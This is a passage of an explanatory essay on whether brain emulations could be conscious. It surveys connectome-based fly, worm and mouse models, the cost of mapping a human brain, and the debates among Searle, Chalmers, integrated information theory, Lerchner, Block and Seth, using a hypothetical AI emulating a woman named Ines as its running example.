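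The brain model and virtual body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust collects on the fly, the program activates touch neurons in the brain model. If the activity reaches certain descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body, separate software makes the body groom itself. Similar software, trained to imitate real flies, controls walking. Eon Systems compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine.

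The brain model therefore influences when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but not how it moves its legs. Eon's team used only a few of the more than 1,000 descending neurons and chose by hand how strongly each one affects the body. They call the visual signals "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does. The feeding and grooming responses appeared in Shiu's model before it had a body. Eon also warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone is enough to recover an animal's whole range of behaviour.

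Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, responded with an experiment that her team called the digital sphinx. They connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. It succeeded, even though worms have no legs, because a trainable network between the worm's neurons and the fly's muscles did all the learning. The walking was therefore not evidence that the brain model was right.

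Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, raised a similar doubt about Eon's fly in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to the body in this way, and that Eon had not published enough detail to show that its model was more accurate than a random network. The Transmitter reports that Eon joined the parts with reinforcement learning, while the company says it used imitation learning and hand-set links. Either way, the ability to walk came from outside the brain model. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

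Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* pointed out weaknesses in it too. One noted that Brunton's team had not replaced the worm's wiring with random connections to see whether the fly still walked. Another suggested that the worm's circuits might have helped the fly walk, since crawling and walking both need a rhythm. A third asked how the team would have discovered that their model was meaningless if they had not known it from the start.

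The AI would face the same problem with Ines. If it trained flexible software on recordings of her voice to turn her simulated brain activity into speech, the speech might sound exactly like her even if the brain model was badly wrong. To test for this, it could scramble the brain model's connections and see whether the speech got worse.

Better maps may eventually replace the hand-set links between brain and body. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* maps an adult fly's brain together with its nerve cord, the equivalent of our spinal cord. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist who worked on the map, told The Transmitter that earlier ones were "kind of a brain in a vat". The new map indicates that the neurons driving a body part respond mainly to sensory neurons in the same part. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* also reports that local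 modules share much of the control of walking and flying. If people are even partly similar, a scan that stopped at Ines's neck would miss some of what controls her movements.

### Two kinds of mouse model

A mouse has about 70 million neurons. The MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 of them in one mouse's visual cortex, for close to 20 hours in total, and then imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. That volume is about 0.2% of the brain. It contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. By January 2025, people had corrected the tracing of only about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals.

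Eric Wang and colleagues (2025) used recordings of this kind to build a model that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex will respond to new videos. They trained a neural network on 900 minutes of activity from about 67,000 neurons, along with the animals' running speed and pupil movements. They could adapt the network to another mouse by retraining only its input and output stages. Its artificial neurons developed preferences for orientation and position like those of the real ones.

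The network's design does not come from the mouse's wiring, so in Sandberg and Bostrom's terms it is a simulation, even though it predicts individual neurons instead of whole animals. An AI could learn a lot about how a mouse sees by showing the network millions of videos, but the network leaves out most of what a mouse does.

A second project started from the biology. In November 2025, Dueweke (2025) at the Allen Institute in Seattle announced a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex" with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Japan, a partner, says the teams ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model divides each neuron into a branching tree of compartments. One second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute (Liarokapis, 2025, *Simulation of How Brain Works*), so a thousand-year life would take 32,000 years at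 that speed.

The word "copy" is misleading here, because the model doesn't copy any particular mouse. GeekWire reports that the researchers built it from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, which pool data from many animals. The animation in the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* shows the cortex at rest, with no task to perform. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese team, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that the simulation was a technical feat but "only the first step".

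The number of neurons in a model is a poor guide to how much of a brain it reproduces. Researchers have simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain contains, on a cluster of more than 14,000 graphics processors. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the model's makers estimated its connections from brain scans made up of cubes three millimetres wide, then adjusted the model until its overall activity resembled a volunteer's scans. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Nobody could use it to recover the volunteer's memories, because the data did not include individual synapses.

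### Memories in a preserved brain

An emulation of Ines would also need her memories, so the scan would have to capture whatever stores them. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists, some of them specialists in how brains store memories. Of these, 70.5% agreed that brains maintain long-term memories mainly through patterns of connection and the strengths of synapses. But the respondents did not agree on which physical features matter or how fine a scan would have to be. The median respondent gave about a 40% chance that someone could extract any long-term memories from a static picture of a brain's structure.

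These are informed guesses about something nobody has yet demonstrated. The question was also only about extracting any memories at all, which is much easier than extracting enough to run Ines for a thousand years.

Doctors seem more doubtful about a related prospect. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (2026), 27.9% of doctors found it plausible that preserving dying people could allow some form of revival, while 47% found it implausible. But few doctors study memory, and revival might mean repairing the original tissue instead of running a copy.

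Experiments on worms offer a little direct evidence. According to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after researchers cooled them to a glassy state and revived them. This suggests that at least some memories survive when brain activity stops, so a static scan might capture them. But one of the article's authors did the experiment, and nobody has independently repeated it. The revived worms also kept all their original chemistry, including anything a scan would miss.

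### The distance to a human brain

The figures below, from Zanichelli and colleagues, show how much larger a human brain is than the nervous systems researchers have mapped. The last column is calculated from the neuron counts.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses mapped | Share mapped | Neurons in a human brain for each one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 5,000 | all | about 290 million |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 50 million | whole brain | about 610,000 |
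| Mouse | 70 million | 523 million | 0.2% | about 1,200 |
| Human | 86 billion | 150 million | 0.00007% | 1 |

If a successful emulation must do everything the animal does, none exists to compare with a human brain. BAAIWorm is the smallest biologically detailed model discussed here that reproduces even one behaviour in a virtual body. A human brain has about 630 million times as many neurons as BAAIWorm, a gap of nearly nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten). For Shiu's fly model, the gap is nearly six orders of magnitude in neurons and six to seven in synapses.

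Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, but human neurons are larger and harder to trace. Imaging the brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. In the cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers have imaged, experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, correcting a whole brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work.

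Better software is already reducing the need for human correction, and an AI with its own factories might not care about the rest of the cost. But it would need more than money and microscopes to learn how the mapped cells behave. A test of progress may come from a young zebrafish. Researchers recorded about 70,000 of its neurons for two hours and are now mapping the same fish's wiring. If a model built from that wiring can predict activity it was not fitted to, especially the effects of switching neurons on and off, there will be more reason to think that a scan of Ines could be enough.

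All of these tests compare voltages, firing rates and movements, and Zanichelli and colleagues explicitly leave consciousness out of their report. Eon's virtual fly eats when it reaches food, but nothing in its brain model corresponds to hunger, so even a functionalist has good reason to doubt that it feels hungry. Adding the missing hormones and circuits would weaken a functionalist's doubt but not a biological naturalist's.

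## Arguments over whether a simulated mind would be conscious

Suppose engineers overcome those problems and the AI runs an emulation of Ines that writes, jokes and complains as she did. If somebody asks the simulated Ines whether she is conscious, she will say yes, because the living Ines would have. An accurate emulation would give that answer whether or not it was conscious, so philosophers and neuroscientists have looked for arguments that don't depend on what the emulation says.

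### Storms and sums

The American philosopher John Searle made the best-known case against conscious programs in his 1980 article *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us all drenched (quoted in Bishop and Nasuto, *From Maps to Metabolism*, 2026), and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated mind to understand anything.

Searle supported the comparison with a thought experiment. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to produce answers that a Chinese speaker might give, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so he concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Critics answered that the understanding might belong to the whole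 system of man, rulebook and paper. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand a word. But this may show only that he would be unaware of any second mind that his work supported.

Some critics proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron, which is close to what the AI does with Ines. Searle replied by imagining a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with each valve standing for a synapse. He thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes copy the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce mental states. He accepted that machines could think, since he regarded brains as machines, but held that any other thinking machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's.

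The comparison with storms has a weakness, because simulating some things does reproduce them. A simulated pocket calculator that shows 12 when someone enters 7 + 5 has really added the numbers, and a simulated chess player can beat a living one. A storm has to move air and water, which a simulation of a storm doesn't do. Adding requires only that the right answers follow from the numbers entered, so anything that reliably produces them is adding. Searle thought consciousness was like storms and digestion, while functionalists think it is more like calculation. The comparison can't settle which of them is right, because only people who already agree with Searle will find it persuasive.

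Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, argue that the word "simulation" covers several relations. A computer externally simulates a storm if an observer reads its numbers as pressures and temperatures. It implements a computation if its physical states change as the computation requires for every input. It intrinsically realises the computation if those states are also real causal divisions in the machine, not just groupings that suit an observer. An emulation could have all three relations to Ines's brain at once, so calling it a simulation doesn't show that it lacks consciousness. To show that, a critic has to name something that her brain has and the machine lacks. Kanai and Ma don't claim that every simulation is conscious, and their conclusion depends on assuming that consciousness is a matter of causal organisation.

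### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In the 1990s, David Chalmers gave a more direct argument for functionalism. He began by assuming the view he wanted to refute, that a silicon copy of Ines's brain, with a chip doing the job of each neuron, would feel nothing.

1. Surgeons replace one of Ines's neurons with a chip that responds to incoming signals exactly as the neuron would have. They go on until no neurons remain.
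2. Since each chip does its neuron's job, the rest of the brain carries on as before, and Ines behaves and speaks just as she would have done.
3. She is conscious at the start and, by assumption, not at the end. Her experience must either stop suddenly at some particular neuron or fade along the way.
4. If it stops suddenly, a single neuron makes the difference between a rich experience and none. Chalmers knew of no other law of nature that behaves like this.
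5. If it fades, there is a stage at which Ines looks at a ripe tomato, experiences a washed-out pink, and sincerely reports a vivid red. She is rational and attentive, and nothing has gone wrong with her thinking, yet she is mistaken about everything she experiences.
6. Chalmers found this implausible too, so he concluded that her experience would probably not fade at all.

This argument leaves open whether the silicon Ines has the same experiences as the living one. She might see blue where the living Ines sees red. Chalmers imagines surgeons building a silicon duplicate of part of Ines's visual system and connecting both versions to a switch. Each time they flip it, the tomato changes from looking red to looking blue, or back again. Both circuits send the same signals to the rest of her brain, so she never notices or mentions the change. Chalmers thought it very unlikely that someone watching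 closely could miss it. He concluded that two systems with the same fine-grained organisation have the same experiences, a principle he called organisational invariance. He offered it as a probable law of nature and accepted that people can imagine exceptions.

Searle had told a similar story in which the patient goes blind as the chips go into his brain. The patient wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report that he sees a red object. Chalmers objected that this patient has new thoughts, such as the wish to cry out, although nothing in the organisation of his brain has changed to account for them.

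Other critics reject the premise that Ines would notice a change in her experience. Bram van Heuveln and colleagues argued that Chalmers confuses having a different experience with noticing the difference. To notice it, Ines would have to compare the blue with her memory of the red, and her memory would give her no sign that they differed. People can also be badly wrong about their own experience. For example, some patients blinded by brain injuries insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that those patients' brains are malfunctioning, while Ines's is not.

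The philosopher Andreas Mogensen disputes that consciousness must either stop suddenly or fade. He suggests that the boundary of consciousness may be vague, like the boundary of baldness, and that conscious brain activity may have a structure that belongs to it as a whole. If both are true, Ines might pass through stages at which she is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not, instead of through a long series of clear but faint experiences. The neuroscientist Anil Seth questions whether the surgeons could begin, because he doubts that any chip could do everything a living neuron does.

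The argument also ends with one chip for each neuron, wired together like a brain, whereas the AI would more likely use an ordinary computer, whose processors update the simulated neurons in turn. Chalmers extended the chain of cases to cover this by imagining a tiny demon doing each neuron's job, then fewer demons each handling more neurons, until a single demon updates slips of paper that record the state of every neuron. Chalmers thought experience would survive to the end because the slips would still affect one another in the pattern that the neurons did, but supporters of one leading scientific theory think it would not.

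### Looking at the hardware

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory, which locates consciousness in the physical causes and effects within a system. Its supporters start with features they think every experience has, such as being unified, and work out what a physical system must be like to have them. They conclude that the system's parts must affect one another in such a way that dividing the system, however it is done, would lose some of those effects.

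Imagine two switches, A and B, that update together once a second. If each copies the other, their present states fix their next ones. Now cut the link from B to A and feed A random signals, and its next state becomes a coin toss. The pair has lost something that depended on the connection. If each switch had copied only itself, cutting the links between them would have changed nothing, and the pair would have no integrated information. For larger systems, the theory's measure is roughly

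$$\varphi_s = \min_{\theta}\, \varphi(\theta),$$

where $\varphi(\theta)$ is the causal power lost when the cut $\theta$ divides the system. The minimum matters because a system that can be divided somewhere without loss is really two systems. A set of parts with a higher $\varphi_s$ than any set overlapping it is a complex, and only complexes are conscious. Another quantity, $\Phi$, adds up the causal structure within a complex and measures how much consciousness it has.

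In integrated information theory, only physical parts count toward consciousness, so a program can't make a computer conscious just by describing a brain. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, compare a simulated brain to a simulated giant star, which doesn't bend space-time around the computer. Searle makes a similar comparison with a simulated storm, but the theory also includes a way to calculate how conscious a physical system is.

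Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, did the calculation for a very small case. They designed a simple computer to simulate a network of four on-off units, which has 16 possible states. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) describe how the computer works in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*. Of its 117 units, four hold the current state of the simulation and others hold the network's rules as a program. A selector circuit combines the two to find the next state, and a clock stops the computer from recording it too soon. The computer needs eight updates for each step of the network, but it reproduces the network's states in the same order for as long as both run.

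According to the theory, the four-unit network is a single complex with a high $\Phi$ for its size. The computer as a whole has a $\varphi_s$ of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, none with a $\Phi$ above 6. The researchers then replaced the network with one that follows Rule 110, a rule of the same kind as Wolfram's Rule 30, and had the computer simulate that. The new network had a very different causal structure, but the computer's structure hardly changed. If the theory is right, whatever those small complexes experience depends very little on what the computer is simulating.

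Marshall and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks, components that many signals have to pass through. They argue that larger computers of the same design would also break up, however sophisticated their programs. On this view, a computer could simulate every neuron in Ines's brain and write her novel without any part of it having an experience like hers.

A functionalist could accept all these numbers but reject the conclusion. If someone flipped the computer's unit for P between steps, the other three units would then change exactly as Q, R and S would have changed in the network. The computer therefore seems to reproduce the network's pattern of causes, which Chalmers thought would survive on the demon's slips of paper. The theory's supporters agree with functionalists about how the machine works but disagree about which of its causes matter. They reply that the four units don't act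 on one another directly, because every influence passes through the same clock and selector.

The replacement story is also a problem for the theory. Murray Shanahan used versions of it in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) to question the claim that human-level AI on conventional hardware can't be conscious. If surgeons gradually moved Ines's brain activity onto an ordinary computer, the theory implies that her experience would disappear while she kept describing it. The theory's supporters accept that someone could describe experience without having it.

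Critics say this makes the theory untestable. As *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* acknowledges, a network without feedback loops can reproduce the behaviour of any network that has them, yet its $\varphi_s$ is zero, which under the theory means it is not conscious. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment could confirm such a difference in consciousness, because both networks would pass every behavioural test. Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, answers that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, so researchers have a reason to trust human reports that doesn't apply to a loop-free network's reports. This is a fair defence of experiments on people, but researchers still have no independent way to check whether the theory is right about a machine.

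Different hardware could change that conclusion. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and work in parallel, might come closer to this than ordinary computers, and Marshall and colleagues propose to analyse them. Much would depend on the chip's design, because in many existing neuromorphic chips one circuit updates hundreds of simulated neurons in turn, which might bring the bottleneck back.

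To make the simulated Ines conscious, the AI would probably have to build a physical part for each neuron that contributes to her experience, though this hardware would not improve the novel. Those neurons might be a minority. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four fifths of a person's neurons, and the theory's supporters think it contributes little or nothing to experience because its circuits work mostly in separate modules.

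### Whether computation is only a description

Lerchner argues in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that no computation could produce experience, because computation is not a physical process in its own right. Physical quantities such as voltage vary continuously, and a mind that already has experiences must divide them into a finite set of meaningful states before there are any symbols to compute with. Lerchner therefore thinks functionalists are wrong to explain experience by computation, since computation depends on experience. He works at Google DeepMind, but his paper states that it does not reflect his employer's views, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026).

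To illustrate the argument, suppose a circuit's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high means 1 and low means 0, the circuit computes AND, because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high means 0 and low means 1, the same circuit computes OR, because it gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing in the circuit's physical properties determines which of the two it computes. Lerchner's own example is a changing voltage that could represent Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or a series of stock prices, depending on how someone reads it.

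An older version of the argument, made by Hilary Putnam in 1988, goes further. He argued that if people may match physical states to computational ones however they like, every ordinary object runs every program. For example, a program that passes through ten states can be matched to a rock by pairing each state with the rock's condition at one of ten successive moments. Bishop has argued that if running the right program were enough for consciousness, there would then be conscious minds in everything, which is absurd.

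Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that labels depend on an observer and can't produce experience. But they point out that the voltages in a circuit affect one another in the same way whatever anyone calls them. Swapping the labels 1 and 0 changes the circuit's description from AND to OR, but doesn't change how it behaves. The rock's ten conditions match one run of the program, but they don't show what the rock would have done with a different input, whereas a real computer would have responded correctly. If consciousness depends on this kind of causal organisation, it doesn't matter that the labels are arbitrary.

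Bishop and Nasuto side with Lerchner, replying that somebody still has to decide which physical differences count as separate states and where the system ends, and that the physical facts don't settle these choices. Ma and Kanai agree that scientists have to make such choices, but say that experiments can show them to be wrong. If a biologist divides a heart into parts that don't explain how it pumps, disturbing those parts will produce results the biologist didn't predict. Their argument seems to answer Lerchner's claim that computation is only a description, but it doesn't show that an emulation is conscious, because two ways of dividing a machine into parts might both predict its behaviour and still suggest different answers about what it feels.

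Another reply, *Computation enables action exploding the simulation fallacy*, objects that there is nothing magical about biological brains. Lerchner can agree, because he accepts that an artificial system's physical constitution might make it conscious and denies only that its program could. He and the supporters of integrated information theory would both tell the AI to look at the machine instead of the software, but only the theory's supporters have a formula for what to look for.

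### Testing the theories on people

The Cogitate Consortium tested integrated information theory against global neuronal workspace theory in an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025. According to the workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it to many specialised systems at once, such as those for memory, speech and planning. Many of its supporters think a machine with the same arrangement could be conscious, so the two theories have different implications for Ines. Supporters of each theory agreed in advance which results would count against it, and researchers who supported neither ran the tests.

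The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity in three ways, one of which used electrodes that surgeons had already implanted in some people with epilepsy.

| | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where activity reveals what a person sees | The back of the cortex | The prefrontal cortex, at the front | Both places, but little at the front about some features, such as which way a face was turned |
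| How long the activity lasts | As long as the image | A burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes | As long as the image in parts of the back; mostly no second burst |
| Which areas synchronise | Areas at the back, throughout | Front and back, briefly | Some synchrony between front and back; none that lasted within the back |

Each theory got some predictions right but failed on one that its supporters considered important. The missing synchrony was a problem for integrated information theory because its supporters expect conscious experience to depend on areas at the back of the brain acting as a unit. The workspace theory predicted a second burst of activity when a picture vanished, since people presumably notice the change, but that burst did not appear.

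These results bear only loosely on whether a machine could be conscious. Either theory could be wrong about where consciousness arises in the brain and right about the principle behind it. The experiment also didn't test whether hardware matters, since every participant had a human brain. Integrated information theory has other evidence in its favour. It led researchers to a clinical measure of how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is, and Marshall and colleagues report that this measure reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious states in sleep and anaesthesia. But even if complex, unified activity accompanies consciousness in people, the two may not be the same thing. In 2023 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called the theory pseudoscience.

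Nobody can calculate $\varphi_s$ for a human brain either. There are $2^{n-1}-1$ ways to divide $n$ units into two groups, which gives 7 for Findlay's network and about $8 \times 10^{34}$ for the 117-unit computer. The team could analyse the computer only because its bottlenecks allow shortcuts. Kanai, Albantakis and others make a related complaint that the workspace theory has no exact definition of a workspace that researchers could apply to any system. Albantakis notes that two neurons connected to a tiny network with feedback might qualify as a workspace.

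### Indicators and forecasts

In a 2023 report, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues tried to assess AI systems for consciousness without deciding which theory is correct. They assumed for the sake of argument that the right computations are enough for consciousness. They then drew 14 indicators from several scientific theories, each a feature that a conscious system would have if one or another of those theories were true. The indicators include feedback in the processing of sensory information, a workspace of limited capacity that broadcasts its contents, a way of monitoring how reliable the system's perceptions are, and the pursuit of goals by an agent that learns. The more indicators a system has, the more seriously they think people should take the possibility that it is conscious.

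They looked at how systems work inside because a language model can learn from human writing to describe feelings it doesn't have. They concluded that no existing system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with all the indicators. Chalmers reached a similar view of language models in 2023, and thought later models might have the features these lacked.

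An accurate emulation of Ines would have nearly all of the 14 indicators because it would reproduce whatever feedback, workspace and self-monitoring her brain has. But this would be evidence of consciousness only to people who already accept the method's starting assumption. The team left integrated information theory out of the list because the theory conflicts with that assumption, which Searle would also have rejected.

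Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median expert thought there was a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20% chance that one will exist by 2030, and a 65% chance by 2100. The experts also expected the public to disagree considerably about whether such systems had experiences.

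These figures reflect the views of a particular group. The participants who agreed to be named include Chalmers, Butlin and Sandberg, who have all written about machine consciousness as a real possibility, and Chalmers also commented on the survey while Caviola and Saad were developing it. Searle's followers would have given very different numbers. Still, the forecasts show that many people who have thought hard about the question think conscious computers are likely, and an AI that ran billions of emulations could not reasonably treat the chance that they were conscious as negligible.

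### A model of Ines and an emulation of Ines

Most of these arguments concern emulations. They lead to different conclusions when applied to a behavioural model, such as a language model that imitates Ines after reading her interviews.

| View | Behavioural model | Emulation on an ordinary computer | Emulation on brain-like hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle | Not conscious | Not conscious | Conscious only if the hardware has the brain's causal powers |
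| Organisational invariance | No reason to expect Ines's experiences | Conscious, if detailed enough | Conscious, if detailed enough |
| Workspace theory, applied to machines | Conscious only if the model has a workspace | Probably conscious | Probably conscious |
| Integrated information theory | At most, tiny separate complexes | At most, tiny separate complexes | Possibly conscious |
| Lerchner | Not conscious | Not conscious | Conscious only because of its physical constitution |

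The first two rows differ over emulations but give little comfort to anyone who hopes to survive as a behavioural model. Kanai and Ma explain why functionalists should not be satisfied with matching behaviour. Let $x$ be an internal state of a system and let $b_x(w)$ be the output it gives after a series of inputs $w$. Someone who cares only about behaviour will treat two states $x$ and $y$ as the same whenever

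$$b_x(w) = b_y(w) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

By that standard, Ines's brain is equivalent to a table listing the right response to every possible series of inputs. Even if she received only one yes-or-no signal a second, a table covering one minute would need about a billion billion rows ($2^{60}$) for the final second alone. Hardly anyone thinks that looking up a row in such a table would feel like being Ines. Kanai and Ma therefore also require the internal parts of the two systems to respond the same way when somebody interferes with them.

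A language model is much more than a table, but its parts don't correspond to the parts of Ines's brain, so the replacement argument doesn't apply. The same model can also imitate Ines in one conversation and her neighbour in another. If the model has experiences, there is little reason to think they resemble those of the person it is imitating.

Emulations also vary in how closely they copy the brain. The AI might find that it can replace the part of the emulation that controls Ines's balance with a much simpler program and get the same results. If it does the same with her vision, memory and moods, it will eventually have a behavioural model. Chalmers's argument doesn't apply to these replacements, because it covers only those that preserve the brain's fine-grained organisation. So even if functionalism is true and the first emulation is conscious, later, more efficient versions might not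 be.

An AI that wanted only to know what people would do might have no reason to stop, and would probably run whichever version used less energy. An AI that wanted to know what human lives feel like from the inside would have a reason to care whether the simulated people were conscious, but it would need a theory of consciousness that it trusted, because the simulated people would report the same things either way. Either AI would have a reason to care if consciousness has physical effects of its own, a possibility that Bishop and Nasuto take seriously. An unconscious emulation might then behave differently from the living Ines, and the AI could find the difference by comparing the two before it let her die.

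## Whether a mind needs a living body

Ines's brain spends much of its time regulating her body. It adjusts her heart rate when she stands up, makes her hungry before she runs short of energy, and constantly receives signals from her gut, skin and muscles. An emulation of her brain alone would have no body to regulate or receive signals from. Some philosophers and neuroscientists think it would therefore have no experiences, however accurately it copied her neurons.

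Their arguments often run together three claims:

1. Having a body shapes the way humans think and feel.
2. Nothing can have experiences without a body of some kind.
3. Nothing can have experiences without a living body.

Hardly anyone disputes that the body shapes feelings. When Ines dreads a phone call, her heart pounds and her stomach tightens, and the dread would feel different without these reactions. A simulated body could have the same effect on an emulation of her brain, which would need only the right signals at the right moments, and a program can calculate those.

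Whether a simulated body could satisfy the second claim depends on what counts as a body. If a body is whatever a brain regulates and uses to act on its surroundings, a simulated one may qualify. If it has to be a physical object that can run down or break, the AI would need to give Ines a robot body.

A simulated body can't satisfy the third claim. A simulated stomach doesn't digest food, and running a program that describes growth and healing doesn't make a chip grow or heal. Some researchers in artificial life have said that programs that copy themselves and evolve are literally alive, but defenders of the third claim mean physical life. The AI therefore needs to know which claim an argument supports, because a good argument for the first or second may not support the third.

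### Experience and staying alive

Anil Seth makes a detailed case for the third claim in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, a 2025 article that drew many published replies. He starts from the idea that brains perceive by predicting. Ines's brain guesses what is causing its sensory signals, compares the signals it expects with the ones that arrive, and either revises the guess or acts to make it come true. When she looks at a cup, her brain uses prediction to find out what is there, but it predicts her blood pressure in order to control it, so that prediction works more like the setting on a thermostat. Seth thinks moods and emotions come from these predictions about the body. That would explain why they feel good or bad, since they concern how well the body is doing.

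He connects this to life through a quantity called free energy, which can be written as

$$F = -\ln p(s) + D.$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of the signals $s$ that the organism receives, according to its model of the world, and $D$ measures how far its guess about their causes is from the best guess available. The first term is the surprise. A temperature reading with a probability of 0.5 under the model has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprise of 6.9. Since $D$ is never negative, $F$ can't be lower than the surprise, so an organism that keeps $F$ low will mostly stay in states that are likely under its model, which for a healthy animal are ones it can survive.

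Single cells also keep themselves within survivable limits. Unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself, they continually rebuild their own parts, including the membrane that separates them from their surroundings. Seth suggests that the free energy in a cell's metabolism and the free energy in perception may in some physical sense be the same, though he acknowledges that scientists dispute what this means. If he is right, experience depends on living matter, down to the metabolism of single cells.

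The simulated Ines would lack this connection, because nothing her simulated body does to regulate itself keeps the computer running. If she stopped eating, her simulated cells would fail but the computer would keep running. She would stop if somebody cut the power, even if she had eaten well.

A functionalist will reply that $F$ is a number, and that a computer can keep it low too. Seth accepts that people can run predictive processing as an algorithm, but he thinks the algorithm leaves out most of what happens in a brain. Nitric oxide, for example, carries messages by drifting freely through cell membranes, so a replacement neuron would need to detect it in a huge number of places. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful chemicals. These details make it harder to separate what a brain does from what it is made of. But a functionalist can add these chemicals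 to the emulation. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, including the chemistry inside cells takes ten million times as much computation as modelling only the firing of neurons. That would make the emulation much harder for the AI to run, but it doesn't show that the emulation would feel nothing.

Some commentators also doubt that Seth has found anything special about life. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and concludes that nobody is likely to set convincing limits on what a conscious system can be made of. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's general position but calls Seth's reliance on predictive processing "probably a wrong turn".

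Seth distinguishes two versions of his view. In the weaker one, we can understand consciousness only by remembering that we are living things. In the stronger one, consciousness depends on living material. He finds the weaker version easier to defend, but only the stronger one would rule out a conscious emulation. He also allows that living things need not contain carbon, and he says his whole case may be wrong.

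The neurologist Antonio Damasio has argued since the 1990s that feelings arise from homeostasis, the work of keeping the body within the limits that allow it to survive. On his account, the brain continually maps the state of the body, and a basic feeling of being someone grows out of that map and its use in regulation. A functionalist can accept nearly all of this, because an emulation with a simulated body would have the map and use it in the same way. Damasio's own proposals don't rule out feeling in a machine that isn't alive. In 2019 he and Kingson Man suggested building robots from soft, easily damaged materials and having them look after themselves, in the hope that they would develop something like feelings.

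### Mechanisms below the level of computation

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, which is the mechanism that carries it out. For example, relays and gears can both carry out the role of adding numbers. Most scientific theories of consciousness describe roles and assume that the realizer doesn't matter. Block thinks it may, and his main candidate is the combination of electrical and chemical signals in animal nervous systems.

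Block's evidence comes from evolution. Comb jellies, which may belong to the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree, have a nervous system that is largely electrical and makes little use of chemical synapses. Every animal considered a plausible candidate for consciousness, from insects to mammals, has an electrochemical one. This could mean that experience needs the chemistry, or that chemical synapses are better for learning and animals that learn well went on to evolve complicated behaviour. Block recognises the second possibility, and a comparison based on so few ancient lineages can't exclude it.

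One functionalist reply is that whatever physically carries out a role has a role of its own at a finer scale. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025) discusses Block's answer that anyone who keeps moving to finer scales will eventually reach something that isn't a computation. A functionalist can agree that the bottom level is physical and still ask why experience should depend on it. The AI could emulate ions crossing membranes as well as neurons firing, and Block would need to explain what the emulation still lacked.

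In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block made a comparison like Searle's, using freezing instead of a rainstorm. Carroll objected that a simulated person in a simulated storm would report getting wet. Seth's answer to this objection is that the report is evidence of a feeling only if computation is enough for feeling, which is the point in dispute.

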